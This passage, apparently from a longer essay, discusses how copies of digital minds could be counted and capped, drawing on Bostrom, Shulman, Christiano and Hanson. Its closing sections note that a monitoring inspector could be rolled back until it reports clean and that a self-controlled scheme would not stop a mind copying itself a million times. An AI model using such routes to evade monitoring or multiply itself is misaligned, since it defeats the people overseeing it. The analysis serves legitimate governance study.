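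A second argument is that the universe may be infinite, in which case random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone does. If Unification were true, nobody could then cause or prevent any experience, because each one would already exist.

Unification would also weaken scientific evidence in such a universe. Whatever the instrument, some observers would misread it. A reading is good evidence because many more observers get the right value than a wrong one. But Unification counts identical experiences once, however many observers have them.

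Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by Arnold Zuboff, who imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching pieces between them until all of each brain's matter is at the other end. You never seem to move, yet you end up at the other end, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that at every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each having an experience, and that which of them is you is a separate question.

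The pain argument is the strongest of these because it needs no assumption about the size of the universe. But it works by showing that Unification has unwelcome consequences, so it will not persuade someone who accepts them.

Bostrom and Shulman take the same view of software and hold that two runs of a program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. They list the number of copies, the number of repetitions and the duration of an experience as separate quantities. On this view, if days 10 to 20 were painful, replaying them doubles the pain, even though the ledger records a single history. Anyone who wants to limit total experience then has to limit computation.

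Bostrom also considers when one computer becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise, then sliding insulation between the halves. Before the insulation goes in, current can bypass a blockage in the upper half of a wire by flowing through the lower half, so the halves work as one machine. Once the insulation is in, each half would respond independently if the two were given different inputs. Bostrom holds that the computer becomes two at this point, even if both halves keep doing the same thing.

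By this test, a computer that performs each basic operation twice and merges the results after every step still has one experience. A standby machine that runs the same mind in step with the first would have a second experience. An engineer might also call a saved file on a disk a backup, but the file isn't running a mind, so it would have no experience.

The number of experiences might not be a whole number. Bostrom imagines a computer whose parts each give the right output only 99 percent of the time, but by luck it runs every step of a conscious program correctly. As the parts become less reliable, there is no obvious point at which the experience would suddenly vanish. Bostrom concludes that its quantity shrinks gradually, so a system could have, say, 0.85 of a mind. Ordinary processors are reliable enough that this hardly affects a count of enclaves.

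None of this shows how many people there are. Bostrom leaves personal identity aside, and Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a copy might be a new person or another instance of the original. Applying a law that allows one instance per person would require deciding which it is, and no attestation report can show that.

### When a count is complete

Even a perfect count of attested enclaves equals the number of running copies of a mind only under three conditions.

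**The mind's state never exists in readable form outside an enclave.** Hardware leaks can break this condition, and so can exposure before the protection starts. A brain emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of a scanned brain, begins as scan data that somebody has to process. *Secure homes for digital people* (Christiano, 2021) considers how such a mind could protect itself from its host. One proposed scheme, which uses a quantum computer, fails if an attacker has a copy from before the set-up, because the attacker could make many copies and protect each one separately. Every copy would then look like a properly protected original. Christiano also warns that somebody might persuade a mind to reveal its own source code.

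Every machine able to run the mind has to check the limit, and all of them have to check the same record. In the LessWrong discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, one commenter suggested loading a mind into a special chip and then blowing a fuse so that nobody outside could write to its memory. Another pointed out that someone who could still read the memory could run the mind on other hardware without any limits.

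The number of enclaves may differ from the number of minds. Attestation identifies the code in an enclave, but a single enclave could run ten minds at once, just as one running AI model may serve many conversations. A lease service would count one instance. Counting minds therefore requires inspecting the code as well as its measurement, and even that may not be enough if the program loads minds as data after it starts. The count can also be too high if one large mind is spread over several enclaves. Bostrom and Shulman raise a harder case, in which an AI creates conscious beings within its own thoughts. Neither the number of enclaves nor a list of the programs in them would show how many such beings there are.

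An imitation falls outside all three conditions. A LessWrong commenter observed that an attacker who sees enough of a mind's inputs and outputs could train a model to predict its responses. The attacker would not need the mind's saved state, and there would be no reason to list the model as a copy in a registry of enclaves.

### Protecting a mind from its host

Limits on copying a mind can also protect that mind. Christiano describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of a mind and tries a billion inputs on it until one produces the desired response. The attack might succeed even if the mind is cautious almost every time, because the attacker needs only one lapse. This is the PIN attack with persuasion in place of guesses, and the mind doesn't remember the failed attempts.

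The proposed defence hides the mind's program with indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic technique for running a program without revealing how it works. This replaces the enclave, but it has the same weakness, because an operator can still restart the program from an old state. Christiano therefore adds a small tamper-resistant device, which works much like the TrInc chip:

1. The device holds a secret key and a counter.
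2. When an input arrives, the device signs it together with the counter's value, then increases the counter.
3. The mind's program accepts the input only if the signature is valid and the number matches the step it has reached.

By day 20 the counter is well past its day-10 value, so the operator cannot get a new input signed for the day-10 state. If the mind wants a copy of itself, it can approve a second device and start the copy with that device's public key.

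A variant needs only devices that hold two secrets each and release only one. The mind chooses 100 such devices when it is created. To run each later step, the operator must supply the new input and name 100 new devices for the following step. The program hashes the input and the new list together into 100 bits, and each bit determines which secret the operator must get from one of the current devices. A different input produces a different string of bits, so at least one device would have to release both secrets. Repeating the same input requires only the secrets the operator already has. Like a ledger, this limits distinct histories but allows exact replays, and it uses up 100 devices at every step.

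These schemes are far from practical. Christiano estimates that obfuscation slows computation by a factor closer to ten billion than to ten. He guesses that future methods could reduce the factor to two, though 10,000 is also plausible. A note in the LessWrong discussion describes the essay as a fun cryptography problem rather than a serious proposal.

A commenter there suggested using a public blockchain instead. The mind would regularly post its name and a hash of its state, wait for the chain to grow, and refuse to continue if it found too many posts from other copies. An attacker could show it a false chain, but that would take a great deal of computation. The commenter acknowledged that this would limit distinct copies but not exact ones, because exact copies would post identical messages.

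### Backups

The same file can be used to restore a mind from backup or to rewind it. Restarting a mind from its day-10 state is a rescue if a fire destroyed the day-20 state, but an abuse if the operator did it to get a more obedient mind. A lease permits the restart in either case, while a strict ledger blocks it even after a fire.

The strict rule can therefore kill the mind. If a ledger like Nimble loses its majority of endorsers, the mind's program will not load any file, even an intact one saved a minute before the failure. A hostile host can also kill the mind without attacking the ledger. If it deletes the latest file, all the older backups become useless, wherever the mind's friends have stored them. One LessWrong commenter worried more about this kind of deletion than about tampering, because the encryption already prevents tampering.

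The same commenter worked out how a mind under Christiano's device scheme could still recover. The device's old signatures remain valid, so someone could load the day-10 backup and replay every signed input from days 10 to 20 in order. The mind would reach its day-20 state and could then accept new inputs. This requires the signing device to have survived and a complete record of the inputs, which a hostile host is unlikely to hand over.

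Bostrom and Shulman recommend something similar for a different reason. They want developers to preserve the most advanced AI systems so that people can revive them later and improve their lives. Saving an instance's full state at every step would be ideal but probably too expensive, so they prefer that developers save it when the instance stops. If even that costs too much, a developer could keep enough data to reconstruct the final state exactly, including the random seeds and what users typed. They suggest that spending about 0.1 percent of a system's running budget on storage might be reasonable.

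If a mind is to have only one history, storing its inputs suits that limit better than storing spare states that anyone could continue in a new direction. But recovering by replay makes the mind live through the lost period again. If Duplication is true, replaying ten bad years adds another ten bad years of experience. Saving the final state avoids the repetition, but the saved state needs protection from anyone who might start it without permission.

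Trusted parties could instead declare the current version lost and approve a restart from an older one, but this power would also let them rewind a mind that had not been lost. The restarted mind would lose everything since the backup, and the commenter asked whether people would accept being returned to who they were ten years ago. The trusted parties also cannot confirm a loss, because a host can hide a mind that it claims to have destroyed. They can wait for the mind's lease to expire, so that any surviving instance has halted, and then bar that instance's state from future restarts, much as Rebound bars withdrawn software releases. This keeps only one instance running, but the mind still has two histories after the backup.

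People who only want to limit simultaneous copies can allow backups. Limiting a program or mind to one history requires either a complete record of its inputs or an exception for emergencies, which somebody has to control.

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, the researcher Anders Sandberg asks whether copies should start with equal shares of the original's property and, if so, what should happen with inactive backups. A court dividing an estate would have to consider those backups, even though a lease or a meter does not count stored files.

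### Arguments for limiting copies

Much of the case for limits comes from how quickly software can multiply. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as a human population would in centuries, as long as somebody can pay for the hardware. If each digital mind received the same basic income as a human, the payments could soon exhaust public funds or fall below what a human needs to survive. Digital minds could also outvote everyone else. Bostrom and Shulman add that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the rule of one person, one vote.

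Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a hypothetical economy of brain emulations, or ems. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons why ems might become very powerful, their speed and the ability to copy them repeatedly. *"Evicting" brain emulations*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, summarises an earlier scenario of Hanson's in which producers copy ems until wages fall almost to the cost of running them. A cap on the number of copies would presumably keep wages higher, but for fewer ems.

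Copying can also harm the copies. Bostrom and Shulman worry that profit-seeking firms or states might create minds with bad lives, and that one unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Asking each copy for consent would not prevent this, because they would all agree. Bostrom and Shulman also compare stealing a digital mind to kidnapping, and cite Hanson's book on the danger that a single act of piracy could destroy much of a state's wealth.

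These arguments call for different limits. Votes and welfare payments depend on how many minds exist at once, so a lease would work for them. Limiting suffering requires a limit on total computation. A mind that fears being rewound needs a limit on histories, and one that could be stolen needs the first condition for a complete count, that nobody can read its state.

### Arguments against, and alternatives

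The most direct objection to a cap on copies is that it restricts reproduction, which many people regard as a basic liberty. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably restrict how fast people reproduced, since some parents would have far more children than they could support. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with that ability, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds. This comparison justifies some regulation, but it does not show that the regulation should be a fixed limit on the number of copies.

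Proposed controls on copying include permits issued under a quota and a requirement that anyone who creates a mind deposit enough money to meet its needs. In elections, people who duplicate themselves could have to share their voting power with their copies. A hidden copy would then gain nothing, so the authority would not have to find every running instance. But it would still have to recognise which voters are copies of each other, and a slightly altered copy might pass as a new individual.

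A cap could also prevent a great deal of good. Shulman and Bostrom note that on many moral views, creating good new lives is valuable, and a future without many flourishing digital minds would be an enormous loss. On other views, nobody has a duty to create happy people, and a cap that prevents some from existing wrongs no one. Someone who holds the first view could still support a temporary cap while institutions adapt.

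A cap on copies also does nothing about a single mind with very strong claims, because it can restrain only claims that come from numbers. Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human can. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that they define the term for individuals but then give large numbers as one way digital minds could qualify.

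### Who discusses enforcement

Shulman and Bostrom describe legal rules such as permits, deposits and shared votes, but do not explain how an authority would detect somebody who ignored them. Bostrom's 2006 paper is about what to count rather than how to enforce a limit.

Bostrom and Shulman go further and think society will need to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including by monitoring privately owned computers. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector with full access to a machine, which would report only whether a crime was taking place and then discard its memories. They cite Hanson's book for this idea too. The inspector's code could be public so that everyone could check it.

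Such an inspector could look for several minds inside one enclave, which attestation alone cannot reveal. But if it ran on the suspect's own computer, the suspect could restart it until it produced a clean report, so the inspector would need protection against rollback too. It would also need a complete list of machines. Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. They wrote in 2023 that it was too early to call for government regulation of digital minds.

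Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, tie the safety of emulation to computer security in general. They consider emulation comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, but expect it to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. They also think emulation would be safer if it arrived early, while slower processors make its effects more gradual. A cap on copies is also vulnerable to this theft, because nobody has required the stolen computer to check the limit.

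Christiano describes the most concrete mechanism, but it enforces the mind's own wishes. Because the mind decides when to approve a second device, the scheme would not stop a mind that wanted a million copies of itself. To cap the number of copies, someone else would have to control which devices the mind may use.
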